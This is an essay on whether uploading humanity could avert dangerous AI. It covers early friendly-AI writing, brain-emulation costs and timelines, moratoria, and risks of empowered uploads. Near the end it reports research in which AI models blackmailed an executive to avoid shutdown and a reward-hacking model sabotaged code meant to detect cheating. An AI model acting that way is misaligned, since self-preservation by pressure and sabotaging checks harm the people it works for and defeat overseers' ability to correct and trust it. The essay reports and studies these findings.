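In 2001 Yudkowsky expected programmers to spend at most a tenth as much time making an AI friendly as they spent on the rest of it. By 2004 he was calling the design of a goal that would not lead the AI to wipe out humanity "the hard part". The second view has proved much more accurate. He had assumed that programmers would write the goal, or a procedure for finding it, into the AI. Developers of neural networks instead mostly train them to behave well and hope that suitable goals form inside. Yudkowsky had warned about that too, writing that an AI that learned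 to make humans smile might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Nobody yet knows how to give a machine a goal as complicated as humanity's extrapolated wishes.

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Novamente, disagreed with Yudkowsky about values but also expected AI to come first. He thought that humanity would almost certainly stop being the dominant species, and that AI would drive the change because it would make the other inventions. He saw two strong options. "AI Big Brother" would be a dictator that valued stability, kept people peaceful and prosperous, and prevented them from building dangerous technology. "AI Buddha" would be free to improve itself without limit, on the principle of maximising happiness, growth and choice. By growth he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in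 the universe. He tentatively preferred the Buddha, but wanted much more research on primitive AIs before anyone decided.

Goertzel included choice because happiness and growth alone would probably not favour keeping the human race. People are far from maximally happy and, in his words, "basically begging to be transcended". But choice was only one of three things to weigh. Where two beings wanted incompatible things, he would side with the one whose choice led to more happiness and growth overall. A person who refused uploading and wanted to keep a body, a house and a garden could therefore easily lose to a crowd of happy uploads who wanted the same matter for computers.

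He also discusses Damien Broderick's novel *Transcension*, in which a superhuman AI rules the Earth and eventually decides that looking after human lives does not fit its other goals. It uploads everyone, partly because uploads are easier to keep safe. All humans are converted in this story, but the AI makes the decision, largely for its own convenience.

Goertzel expected AI to come before the other transformative technologies, and so far he looks right. His plan for making it ethical has had less influence. He wanted to build ethical principles into the basic design of the AI's mind and also teach it good behaviour, whereas today's leading developers rely almost entirely on training.

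### The bird and the airliner

Yudkowsky gave his most careful early judgement in a chapter he drafted (Yudkowsky, 2006) for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). When he announced the chapter, he asked people to redirect their links from *Creating Friendly AI* to it, so he evidently meant it to replace the earlier work as an introduction to the subject.

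A blog post, *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009), reprints part of the passage on uploading. Yudkowsky imagines someone who is nervous about AI and would rather scan individual people into computers, neuron by neuron, and slowly upgrade them until they are extremely intelligent. He says one should ask whether this is possible before asking whether it is desirable, because otherwise people grow attached to options they don't have. He was much less confident than in 2001, and was not sure that friendly AI was either easier or safer than enhancing humans. He said he might change jobs if somebody found an enhancement method that was easier, safer and powerful enough to matter, but he objected to people who assumed that such a method existed. He later became much warmer towards enhancement.

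One of his points was that an emulation needs a computer considerably more powerful than the brain, because it has to reproduce every biological accident that affects how the brain handles information. In *Creating Friendly AI* he had argued that having so much computing power is dangerous, because it makes an AI easier to build but no easier to make friendly. With a thousand times a brain's power in one machine, someone might even create an AI by accident. He thought humanity might survive ten leading AI projects under those conditions but not a hundred, since a project that ignored safety would finish first. Together, these arguments raise a problem for conversion, because a world with enough computing power to emulate everyone would have far more than enough for somebody to build a dangerous AI.

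The emphasis on computing power was largely right, since developers have made AI more capable in large part by training it with more computation. Yudkowsky was less accurate about how that computing power would be used. He expected an AI to become superintelligent largely by rewriting its own code. One of his critics replies, in a comment under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, that human-level AI needs training on a scale comparable to the brain's, so a modest rewrite would not be enough. This argument does not rule out very fast self-improvement by an AI that already has huge computing resources.

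His best-known argument on the subject is an analogy, which Sotala and Yampolskiy report. It is much easier to work out the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it can carry passengers while keeping it alive and healthy. Likewise, it may be easier to work out the principles of intelligence and build an AI than to upload and upgrade a person. Sotala and Yampolskiy offer an analogy for the other side. Someone who knows nothing about architecture but wants a sturdy house may do better to copy an existing house than to design a new one.

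Both analogies are reasonable, but they apply to different tasks. Scanning and emulating a brain is copying, which people might manage without understanding how the brain produces thought. But a copy is only as clever as the original, and it would need major improvements to match a superintelligence. The bird is a good comparison for those improvements, because the person has to survive every change as well as benefit from it. A plan to protect humanity by converting people into AI agents would have to both copy and improve them.

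AI developers adjusted neural networks again and again until the networks performed well, without copying a brain or first working out the principles of intelligence. They still don't fully understand why the networks perform well. In terms of the analogy, they built an airliner by tinkering with a machine until it flew. The analogy was right that the machine would come before the giant bird, but wrong about why.

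In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky complained that neural networks were opaque and that their inventors had not been thinking about the long-term problem of making AI friendly. His "nightmare scenario" was a world with powerful, publicly available techniques that could produce unfriendly AI, but could not produce friendly AI unless researchers redid thirty years of work. The powerful techniques now exist, but no one yet knows whether they can be used to build a reliably friendly superintelligence. If they can't, the 2001 plan of building a friendly AI and then uploading everyone would have to wait for an entirely different kind of AI.

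Yudkowsky also argued in the chapter that faithful copies of people would not be enough, even if they came first. To survive for a million years, humanity needs a yearly risk of extinction close to zero, and even a 50% chance of lasting that long would require a risk of no more than about seven in ten million each year. He thought humanity had already lost if future minds have the same mixture of wisdom and foolishness as the people in history books. An upload that perfectly preserved someone's character would also preserve their foolishness. Chalmers later took comfort in how well people understand human failings, but when the risk has to be this low, that understanding would not help much unless the failings were also corrected.

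### Buying time

In 2015, Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed the existing proposals. They judged uploading the most promising way of enhancing people, mainly because it would free minds from the limits of living tissue. Engineers could alter any part of an uploaded brain without surgery and move the brain to faster hardware as soon as it was available. People who were only partly machine would still be slowed by their biological part. They note that even Kurzweil thought connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

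Sotala and Yampolskiy thought uploading might help for a while but would probably not be enough by itself. Uploads would start with some of AI's advantages, such as running on fast hardware, and could use them to keep unsafe AI under control while researchers developed a safe kind. But AI would probably outperform uploads at everything eventually. Uploads might also be untrustworthy, and competition among them might change their values for the worse. Making people cleverer would also help them invent dangerous technologies, as well as defences. For lasting safety, Sotala and Yampolskiy put more hope in AI that could learn human values. They saw AI modelled on the human mind as a possibly easier but less reliable alternative.

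The first writers on friendly AI expected AI to win in the end partly because engineers can only manage a large software project if the program is easy to modify, while brains did not evolve to be modified. Neural networks are only partly easy to modify. Like brains, they are hard to edit by hand, but engineers can easily copy them, retrain them and build bigger ones. The conclusion may therefore be right, although the reasoning needs some correction.

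The verdict carries less weight because these judgements were not all independent. Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and Goertzel commented on both Yudkowsky's chapter and the 2015 survey. These writers belonged to a small circle and had read each other's work for years. But they seem to have been right about the order of events. Sotala and Yampolskiy worried that research on uploading might itself lead to AI first. AI developers hardly needed that research. By the mid-2020s AI was advancing rapidly, and there were no uploads to give anyone more time.

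## Could everyone be converted in time, and would that stop other AI?

Converting everyone would first require the ability to upload one person, and by December 2026 nobody had uploaded even a fly. Emulating a brain takes a very detailed scan, a reconstruction of the wiring, a model of how the neurons behave and a computer that can run the model. Researchers can now map small brains completely, and they have computers nearly large enough to emulate a human brain. They know much less about how to turn a map of a brain into something that thinks and learns.

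### Scans and wiring maps

In September 2026 a team from Google, the Janelia research campus and other institutions published a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A mouse has about 70 million neurons. By late 2025, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only about 2% of those neurons.

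In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who co-wrote that report, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, for mapping a whole mouse brain. The imaging would occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years and cost $200–300 million. Paying people to correct the software's tracing errors would cost another $7–21 billion.

A human brain is more than two thousand times larger than a mouse's. The most detailed cost estimate for scanning one is in a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which used the AI model Claude for many of its rough calculations. The memo estimates that scanning one human brain with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost roughly $100 billion. A newer method, expansion microscopy, uses a gel to swell the tissue until a light microscope can pick out individual synapses. It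 can also show which proteins sit at each synapse, which electron microscopes mostly cannot. Nobody has yet combined the best version of this method with the fastest existing optics, but the memo estimates that a human scan might then take 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion.

Tracing errors are becoming less of an obstacle. Experts took more than three and a half hours to correct each neuron in the human sample. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. But Zanichelli and colleagues describe a recent AI system, PATHFINDER, whose developers report that it speeds up this work 84-fold on high-quality images. AI will probably do nearly all of the correction eventually, but cutting, staining and photographing the tissue will still take time.

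### From a map to a mind

A wiring map leaves out a great deal. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault lists some of the gaps: the strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal crosses it, and the electrical properties of each neuron. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, also explains how Philip Shiu and colleagues got surprisingly far in 2024 by mostly ignoring them. Let Aᵢⱼ be the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if j inhibits i. Shiu's team set the strength of the connection to

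wᵢⱼ = W × Aᵢⱼ,

where W is one number for the entire brain. Every neuron followed the same simple rule. Its voltage rose with incoming signals and leaked away over time, and the neuron fired when the voltage reached a threshold.

The team set W, the model's only adjustable parameter, so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would strongly activate a neuron that extends its feeding tube. The model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. This is good evidence that wiring determines much of what a fly does. It is weaker evidence about people, because fly brains are much alike and, as Mineault notes, learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. Much of what an upload would need to preserve is what the person has learned.

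Other researchers have since given the simulated fly a body. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed it walking, turning and grooming its antennae under the control of 139,255 simulated neurons. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that this fly cannot form memories. The article also gives it "91% behavior accuracy", but that is probably Shiu's score for predictions about neural circuits, so it would not measure how well the body behaves. After the release of the male fly's map, hobbyists made virtual flies play video games. Mineault looked at the code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". In most of the demonstrations, the fly brain did not really control behaviour from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber, for example, had trained on a single track, could not play others and made little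 use of what it saw.

Even very lifelike movement would not prove that an upload is accurate. A team at the University of Washington connected the wiring map of a roundworm to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The result walked like a real fly, although no such animal exists. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a warning that a model can behave realistically without being biologically accurate. A convincing upload of a person could mislead people in the same way, since a trained network could supply whatever the copied brain lacked.

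The hardest part of modeling a brain is capturing how it learns. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds. But synapses also strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and neurons form and lose connections over days and weeks. An upload without these changes might behave plausibly for a few minutes but would remember none of it. Scientists have had a roundworm's wiring map for nearly four decades, yet the most advanced simulated worm described in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* cannot learn and is not a copy of any particular worm.

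Learning is difficult to study because the microscopes that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can look at the same synapse before and after it changes. The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and examining each one once. A million such measurements might cost $100 million and a hundred million measurements might cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be enough. Drugs and lack of sleep act on the chemistry involved in learning and can change someone's mood, memory and personality, so an upload with slightly wrong rules for learning might be "effectively drunk or insane".

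Researchers could correct some of these mistakes by comparing the model with recordings of the living brain, but they can do very little of this in people. Surgeons have used a single probe to record up to about a hundred of the human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain. Modellers would have to infer how a person's neurons behave from their structure, using rules worked out in smaller animals.

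Computing power is the smallest obstacle to uploading one person. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation by Lu and colleagues of 86 billion simplified neurons, run on about 14,000 graphics chips. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, and its wiring came from low-resolution brain imaging, so it did not reproduce anyone's memories. We are still very uncertain how much computing power a faithful upload would need. The 2008 roadmap's estimates range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, depending on how much biological detail matters.

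### Imitating people from their answers

A language model can already imitate someone without a scan. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes and behaviour, as that person would. The participants took the survey themselves, and again two weeks later to show how consistent their own answers were. The researchers divided the model's agreement with each person by that person's agreement with their own earlier answers. The average score was 0.85, where 1 would mean that the model matched people's answers as well as they matched their own.

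A later test was less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built imitations of people from their answers to many earlier questions, then compared the imitations with the people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between them averaged only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The imitations also varied less than real people do. Adding more personal detail helped predict how people would differ from each other but did not much improve predictions of a particular person's exact answer.

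The two results are compatible because many people give the same answer to a typical survey question, so a model can often be right without capturing much about the individual. Correlation is a harder test because it depends on predicting the differences between people, which conversion would have to preserve. Even a perfect score would show only that a model could simulate a person's questionnaire answers, which is far less than emulating the person.

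### AI's head start

Schons tentatively estimates that a convincing mouse emulation might cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that a first human emulation might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts such a simulation a few decades away. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reads Schons's forecast as being about a generic brain with fixed synapses, so the first human emulation might not be a copy of a particular person or be able to learn.

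AI is advancing on a much shorter timescale. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, November 2026). In March 2025 that length was about an hour. On METR's new and harder tasks, public models now reach up to 27 hours, and the length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. If that continued, AI would be completing tasks that take a person a working year in a little under two years. METR's tasks are largely about software, and trends like this can slow down, but this one would have to slow enormously for a human upload to come first.

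AI could also speed up emulation, but only to a point. The memo's author estimates how long it would take to upload someone if human-level AI arrived tomorrow and put its full effort into the task. Working out how neurons learn would take 3 to 12 months, partly because lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature. Testing the method on mice would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning the first person would take 2 to 4 more. The whole process might take six months if everything worked the first time, but the author expects it to take at least a year and perhaps several. That would be fast by historical standards, but the first upload would still come after the AI that conversion was meant to prevent.

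### Eight billion people

Converting all 8.2 billion people in 20 years would mean converting about 1.1 million a day, or 13 every second. Children born in the meantime would add roughly a third to the total.

The cost of scanning alone makes converting everyone impossible at foreseeable prices. At 16,000 microscope-years per brain, a 20-year programme would need 800 microscopes for every person alive. The memo's author estimates that a scan would cost around $1 billion once the microscopes can be used for several brains. At that price, each day's scans would cost about ten times what the world economy produces in a year. A scan would have to cost about $10,000, a hundred thousand times less, for the whole programme to take about 4% of the world's output. For comparison, the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original roundworm map to roughly $100 in recent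 work on zebrafish, a 165-fold drop over about four decades.

Storing the data would be another problem. Images of one human brain at a resolution of ten nanometres would fill at least 2 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's digital storage totalled around 16 zettabytes in 2025, so the raw images of eight people would fill it. The finished wiring map of one person would need only about 2 petabytes, but storing everyone's would still take about a thousand times the world's 2025 capacity.

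Then the uploads would have to run. The author of *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* starts from a moderately detailed model of the brain, assumes that the program skips synapses while they are idle, and arrives at 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 operations a second per person. At the higher figure, everyone together would need

8.2 × 10^9 × 10^18 = 8.2 × 10^27 operations a second.

The memo uses a forecast that by the end of 2026 the world would have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. Brain simulations cannot use the fastest circuits on these chips, so each one contributes about 6.7 × 10^13 operations a second. The world's total is about 2.7 × 10^21 operations a second, roughly one three-millionth of what simulating everyone would require.

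Memory is a slightly tighter limit. The state of all a person's synapses would take up 3 to 5 petabytes, and an H100 holds only 80 gigabytes. By the memo's estimate, one upload would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips. The table shows how many uploads 40 million chips could run if they did nothing else. Its first row is a much more hopeful case, in which engineers compress a person into a neural network that needs only 10^15 operations a second, about what one H100 can do with its fastest circuits.

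| Chips per person | People the world could run at once | Growth needed to run 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 million | about 200 times |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | about 2 million times |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | about 4 million times |
| 40,000 | 1,000 | about 8 million times |

In the same forecast, the world's stock of chips grows two and a half times between 2026 and 2027, to 100 million. If it kept growing at that rate, it would be four million times larger in about 17 years, just inside the 20-year deadline. But an H100 uses about 700 watts, so 20,000 of them for each person would need more than 30,000 times as much electricity as the world now generates. That is about two-thirds of the power in all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Chips would therefore also have to become thousands of times more efficient.

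Compression would solve most of this, but nobody knows whether it would work. According to the memo, engineers could probably compress a person's behaviour over the next few seconds. It would be much harder to capture how that person's beliefs and memories develop over years, and engineers might have to run the full upload for years to collect the training data. They would still have to scan everyone first.

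Imitation is the only method that could plausibly reach everyone in 20 years, since an AI could interview 1.1 million people a day for two hours each. But it would produce only a rough imitation of each person, and all eight billion people would remain unconverted.

### Would emulation research produce the wrong kind of mind first?

Some people who worry about AI have also worried about emulation research, because they expect it to produce brain-inspired AI before it produces an uploaded person. Researchers would have to scan and model pieces of many brains for decades before they could upload anyone, and AI developers could use the results in the meantime. For example, developers might train a network to reproduce recorded brain activity, as they now train networks to reproduce text. The network could pick up some of the brain's methods even if nobody understood them. Because an AI needs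 only the parts of the brain that help it think, rather than every detail that makes someone who they are, it would probably come first, without the human values that made uploading attractive.

Researchers already train networks of this kind on a small scale. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films, and it learned to predict how the neurons would respond to new films. Its predictions were more accurate when its core was trained on combined data from eight mice than when each mouse had its own core, so the most accurate version was not a model of any one mouse.

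One reply is that the brain's design may be of little use on computer chips because it evolved to suit slow, noisy cells. Some people have therefore suggested funding better scanners but not models of neurons, since scans alone might not help AI much. But this precaution would not stop developers from training a network directly on brain activity, which does not require a model of neurons.

A stronger reply is that emulation research would speed up AI only slightly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. Neuroscience has contributed only a little to recent progress in AI, and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. At the present scale of research this is reassuring, even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. It is less reassuring for a programme to convert humanity,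 which would need far more money. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, which is a crude assumption, $100 billion would bring advanced AI forward by nearly three years.

The argument that brain mapping could lead to dangerous brain-inspired AI was more worrying when AI was weaker. Now AI mostly helps brain mapping, by tracing neurons for researchers, rather than the reverse. The danger from brain-inspired AI is still a reason to be careful, but it adds little to the larger problem that AI is already far ahead.

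### The second transition

If everyone did somehow convert in time, the world would contain no separate AI, but being an upload wouldn't stop anyone from building one. Turchin and colleagues warned about this "second transition". Uploads would have a strong reason to build such an AI, because thinking with a human brain takes a lot of resources.

According to the memo, an upload running on 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour. Even if it ran at five times human speed, the equivalent of one hour of human thinking would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

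Running the simulation faster than a human brain would be hard. It has to update every neuron ten thousand times for each second of the person's life, and all the chips must finish one update before any can start the next. At five times human speed, each update must finish within 20 microseconds, and computing takes about 11 of those. At a hundred times human speed, the limit is one microsecond, which is barely enough for a message to cross the network and return. The emulations Wyeth hopes for, which work a hundred times faster than people, would therefore need very different hardware or a much simpler model of the brain.

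Uploads who kept upgrading themselves could stay ahead of any rival, but only if everyone else stopped improving AI in the meantime. AI is cheaper to run and easier to change, as Yudkowsky's comparison of building an airliner with enlarging a bird implies. It also has no personality to preserve, whereas upgrading an upload could alter the person's, as even a common drug can. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that nobody would hold back without a worldwide moratorium on more advanced AI.

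That moratorium would have to last a long time. If the first upload appears in 2048 and converting everyone takes another 20 years, it would have to hold for 42 years from 2026. If its chance of collapsing is r each year, its chance of surviving T years is about e^(−rT). The chance of lasting all 42 years would be about 66% with a 1% yearly chance of collapse, 28% with 3%, and 12% with 5%.

Hurrying emulation along would help only slightly. The memo's author imagines that human-level AI has arrived, a moratorium is in force and the first uploads are T months away. If the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, the benefit of getting the uploads Δ months sooner is the chance that it would have collapsed in just that interval, which is roughly

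hΔ × e^(−hT).

This gain is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). The author guesses that spending $100 million on emulation beforehand would save about 0.3 months out of 12, which would raise the chance of having uploads before the moratorium ended by at most 0.9 percentage points. Diplomacy that made the moratorium slightly more durable would help more.

The moratorium would have to continue after everyone had converted, because each upload would live on enough hardware to run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. A single person could then do in private what now takes a large company. Somebody would have to check what eight billion people were running, which would be uncomfortably close to checking what they were thinking. The job might fall to a singleton, to the "AI police" that Turchin and colleagues proposed, or to the converted themselves, watching one another.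 Uploads might be easier to monitor than people are now, because they would depend on data centres that an authority could register and inspect. But the authority would have to be powerful and trustworthy, and if it were an AI, somebody would first have to work out how to make a powerful AI trustworthy, which is the problem conversion was meant to avoid.

If governments could enforce a 42-year moratorium on dangerous AI, they would remove the immediate danger without converting anyone. Conversion might still be worthwhile for other reasons, and some uploads might help design a safe AI that could eventually replace the moratorium. After the 42 years, people's safety would depend on whoever had the power to enforce the moratorium.

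## Would a human mind stay trustworthy with an AI's powers?

The people enforcing such a moratorium might themselves be uploads, and everyone else would be relying on their decency. Most people behave decently with the powers they have now, partly because others can reward or punish them. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that no society has found a reliable way to instil chosen values in people, and that the limited success so far often depends on incentives and threats. They were explaining why the same methods might fail with a very powerful AI, but the methods could fail for the same reason with an upload nobody could punish.

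### What one person would gain

The simplest gain is speed. Sotala (2012) notes in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a mind running just 10% faster than its rivals would get more than an extra month of thinking time each year. An upload running at a hundred times human speed, if engineers ever built one, would spend nearly 17 hours of its own time on a ten-minute conversation with a biological friend, which might make the friendship hard to keep up. If a biological colleague took a day to object to a plan, the upload would have had a hundred days of its own time to carry it out.

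Buying more processors would help only up to a point. If a fraction f of the upload's thinking can be split among n processors and the rest has to happen in sequence, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

If 90% of the upload's computation can run in parallel (f = 0.9), a hundred processors make it about nine times faster, and no number can make it more than ten times faster. Sotala suggests that the spare capacity could instead let a mind consider more things at once. That would help a schemer as much as it would help a kind person foresee who might get hurt.

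An upload could also copy itself. Sotala describes saving a copy while it is rested and motivated, then going back to that copy whenever the working version gets tired. This would prevent the mistakes that exhausted people make. But anyone who wants to seize power now has to persuade other people to help, and copying would remove that safeguard. A thousand copies of one person could run an office or an army without recruiting anybody. Sotala estimated that a digital mind might hijack enough home computers to run 12,000 copies of itself, assuming each copy needed only 10^13 operations a second. If an upload needs 10^18, the same computers could not run even one.

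An accurate emulation would forget things just as its original did, but it could record everything it experienced and search the recordings. The recordings would make it harder for the emulation to deceive itself about a broken promise, and probably harder to let go of a grudge. It might also learn to erase memories, including the memory of having done something terrible.

The most dangerous new power is the ability to edit one's own motives. An upload could cure its boredom or procrastination, but it could also deceive itself. Sotala gives the example of an upload that is distressed because its friends keep dying, and gets rid of the distress by giving itself the delusion that they are all still alive. Afterwards it might not want to repair the damage, because nothing would seem wrong to it.

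### The evolved taste for power

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky explained why he expected humans to misuse power. He imagined four equally able people competing to lead a prehistoric tribe. The first admits that he wants the perks, and nobody supports him. The second says that she wants to help the tribe and would do about as well as anyone else, which gives people little reason to choose her. The third lies and promises much more, but the tribe is good at spotting liars. The fourth wins because he promises as much as the liar and sincerely but wrongly believes that he would do far better than his rivals. Over many generations, such contests would favour people who seek power while honestly believing that they want it for everyone's good.

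Yudkowsky thought people also tend to prefer power they can use for any purpose, such as a fortune, to power that depends on serving a cause, such as Gandhi's. They may accumulate the first kind even when this harms the cause. A designed mind would have no such history. If its beliefs did become biased, he argued, they would be about as likely to favour a random tadpole as the AI itself.

This is why he thought people should treat some moral rules as having no exceptions. Suppose that breaking a certain rule is right on one occasion in a hundred. Someone recognises nine in ten of those occasions, but also wrongly feels justified in breaking the rule on one in ten of the others. Out of 1,000 occasions, they will feel justified on 9 where they are right and 99 where they are wrong, so the feeling is correct only about 8% of the time. If they wrongly felt justified on only one in a thousand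 of the other occasions, it would be correct about 90% of the time. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a modest bias can make a sincere conviction usually wrong. Uploading a person would leave the bias unchanged, while giving them many more occasions to act on it and making each mistake far more damaging.

Yudkowsky thought other instincts keep human selfishness within limits, because even in prehistoric times, someone who became a threat to their own society often did badly. An AI whose only goal was its own benefit would have no such limits, and he compared its selfishness to a bacterium's. People also stay loyal to friends even when it doesn't benefit them. Agents who cooperate purely out of self-interest have to be roughly equal in power, and an upload might soon have no equals, so its old loyalties might be the main thing protecting everyone else. But those loyalties evolved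 in small groups whose members could fight back, and nobody knows how well they would last if others couldn't fight back.

### Experiments on power

Psychologists have tested whether power changes how people behave, with mixed results. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky, Magee and colleagues asked some people to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. Everyone then drew a capital E on their own forehead. Of those who had remembered having power, 33% drew it so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the others. This suggested that even thinking about having power makes people less likely to consider someone else's point of view. But the experiment had only 57 participants. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016) repeated one of the paper's experiments at 20 universities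 and online, and found almost no effect.

Experiments that give people real power over money are more informative. *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) took this approach. In the first study, 478 people played a game in which leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn. Leaders could enrich themselves by choosing an option that left the group as a whole worse off. They did so more often when they had more followers, and when they had more freedom of choice. The second study, with 240 people, followed leaders over time. Honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the corrupting effect of power.

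*Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) reported a more hopeful result. Power made people more selfish if being moral was a minor part of how they saw themselves, but less selfish if it was a major part. Choosing carefully whom to upload first might therefore help, although the honest leaders who got worse suggest that evidence of past good character is not enough.

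Together, these experiments support a modest version of Yudkowsky's claim. Power probably makes some people behave worse, and it is hard to tell beforehand which people. The studies can't show how large the effect would be for an upload, because participants could gain only a little money for a short time and the experimenters could stop the game at any time.

### Motives that nobody designed

Yudkowsky also argued that an AI need not share these motives. He thought that recreating them would take social competition, politics and signs of sincerity that are hard to fake, and that these conditions could not all arise by accident. Developers have since come closer to recreating the motives than he expected. They train AI on an enormous amount of human writing, including the excuses of ambitious people, and then reward it for answers that people approve of, which can include answers that only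 seem honest.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, tested AI models in a fictional office job with access to the company's emails. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the AI down. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and models from several other companies did so in most runs. The researchers had deliberately left the AI few other ways to avoid being shut down, so these rates don't indicate how often AI blackmails people in ordinary use. They do show that a mind with no evolutionary history can act as though it wants to survive at someone else's expense.

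Training can also spread bad behaviour from one task to another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues let a model learn to cheat on programming tests. When they then asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time, although nobody had rewarded it for sabotage. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the bad behaviour from spreading to other tasks.

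These results remove much of the advantage that Yudkowsky claimed for AI, at least for AI that developers train in this way, but they don't make uploads any safer. We know beforehand that human minds have a taste for power, while developers are much less sure what motives an AI will end up with. But developers can retrain an AI when they discover a bad motive, and few people would accept a right to retrain a person in the same way.

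### Editing a brain that did not evolve for it

An upload might try to fix its own failings, and it would be tempted to make itself cleverer. Yudkowsky (1996) warned about this in *Algernon's Law*, which proposed that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". If a small genetic change could make people far more intelligent without any drawback, natural selection would probably have spread it already, so any easy improvement is likely to have a hidden drawback. Some of these drawbacks may no longer matter. For instance, a brain that needed twice as much food could have starved a prehistoric hunter, but an upload might only have to pay for more electricity. Other improvements might damage the person's sanity or kindness.

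A deeper problem is that each part of the brain evolved alongside the others and relies on them working normally, so enlarging one region or speeding up another changes the conditions that the rest evolved to handle. Brains can adapt to some changes, though. Sotala and Valpola describe experiments in which mice received a gene for an extra light-sensitive pigment, and their brains learned to use it to see colours that mice normally cannot. People who receive images through a device that stimulates the tongue feel only a tickle at first, but can begin to see with it. These results suggest that a brain may cope well with a new source of information, but they are much weaker evidence that it would cope with changes to its motives.

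The philosopher Peter Suber (2002), in *Saving Machines From Themselves*, argues that a mind made of software will probably be able to edit itself precisely long before it understands itself. He was writing about intelligent machines, but says humans will face the same questions once their tools are precise enough. A software mind could probably work out how to enlarge its memory, but learning how to make itself tell funnier jokes would be much harder and might require experimenting on itself. Suber thinks this would be about as hazardous as learning brain surgery by trial and error. One misplaced bracket in the code could leave the mind too damaged to notice the change.

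Backup copies would protect an upload against many of these accidents, but somebody has to decide when to use them. A crash is obvious, but an edit that makes someone slightly colder is much harder to notice, and the person who has changed may like the result. Sotala suggests trying each edit on thousands or even millions of copies and testing them for a long time, or proving mathematically that the edit doesn't change the mind's goals. The proof would need an exact statement of those goals, and the tests would need at least some way to recognise when a person's values had changed. An upload that wanted to edit itself safely would therefore have to write down many human values, though part of the appeal of conversion was that nobody would have to.

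### A thousand edits

Even very safe edits become dangerous when there are enough of them. Suppose each edit leaves a person's values intact with probability 0.999, and that the edits are independent of each other. The chance that their values survive 1,000 edits is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

If checks catch nine out of ten harmful edits before they take effect, the chance of harm from each edit falls to 0.0001, and the chance of surviving all of them rises to

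0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90.

| Number of edits | No checks | Checks catch 9 in 10 errors | Checks catch 99 in 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
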